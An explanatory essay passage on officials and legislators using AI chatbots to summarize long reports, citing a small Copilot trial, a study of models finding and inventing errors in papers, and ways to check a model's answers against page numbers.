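An AI summary should often be compared with leaving the report unread, rather than with a skilled human summary. Before these tools existed, US state officials said they left about a third of the health research they received unread. Few officials will open page 140 of the International AI Safety Report, but a model can answer a question about it. For example, the report's press release doesn't cover whether the trials on biological weapons agreed with each other, but a biosecurity official could ask a model and get an answer with a page number to check.

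The business department's evaluation included a small test of staff summarizing reports. Those with Copilot took about 13 minutes and averaged 4 out of 5 for accuracy, while those without it took 42 minutes and averaged 2.5. Only eleven people took part, across four kinds of task, so one unusually good or bad summary could account for the difference. The result is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that humans had the advantage, because a civil servant with an hour to spare may write a worse summary than a professional. In the same department, 22% of diary-keepers had seen Copilot present false or misleading information as fact, and people in policy and legal roles found it less suitable for their work.

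Models can also find errors that experts miss. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a study of papers on microbes and cancer, the models' long answers covered most of the key points that three experts had made. A human reviewer found four errors in the presentation of results. GPT-5 found only one of these, but it also found three that the reviewer had missed. Two other models reported errors that were invented or distorted. An official could use a model's list of errors to decide where to look, but would still have to check each one.

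Legislators without staff may gain the most from AI summaries. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where members have no full-time staff, told reporters that she uses AI for almost everything, including policy research. Members of such legislatures responded less to the 2021 emails about AI. A chatbot could give them some of the help that a research service gives members of Congress, but they may have nobody with time to check its answers.

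Asking an AI model specific questions should be safer than asking it for a summary. An aide can ask for the exact sentence that states a finding, its page number and any qualification in the same section, then check that page. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions for checking how a summary expresses certainty, such as whether it drops words like "may" or "suggests", or presents a preliminary finding as established fact. An aide could go through them in a few minutes for the two or three findings that matter to a decision.

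Officials also depend on AI companies for these tools, and the reports assess those companies' systems. There is no known evidence that a chatbot plays down findings about its own developer. But suppliers and customers can restrict what a chatbot will write. The House's version of Copilot, for example, declines to criticize politicians or parties.

AI tools also make it harder to tell whether someone has read a report. A chatbot can now supply a quotation and its page number, so footnotes like those of California's committee staff would be weaker evidence today that anyone had opened the report.
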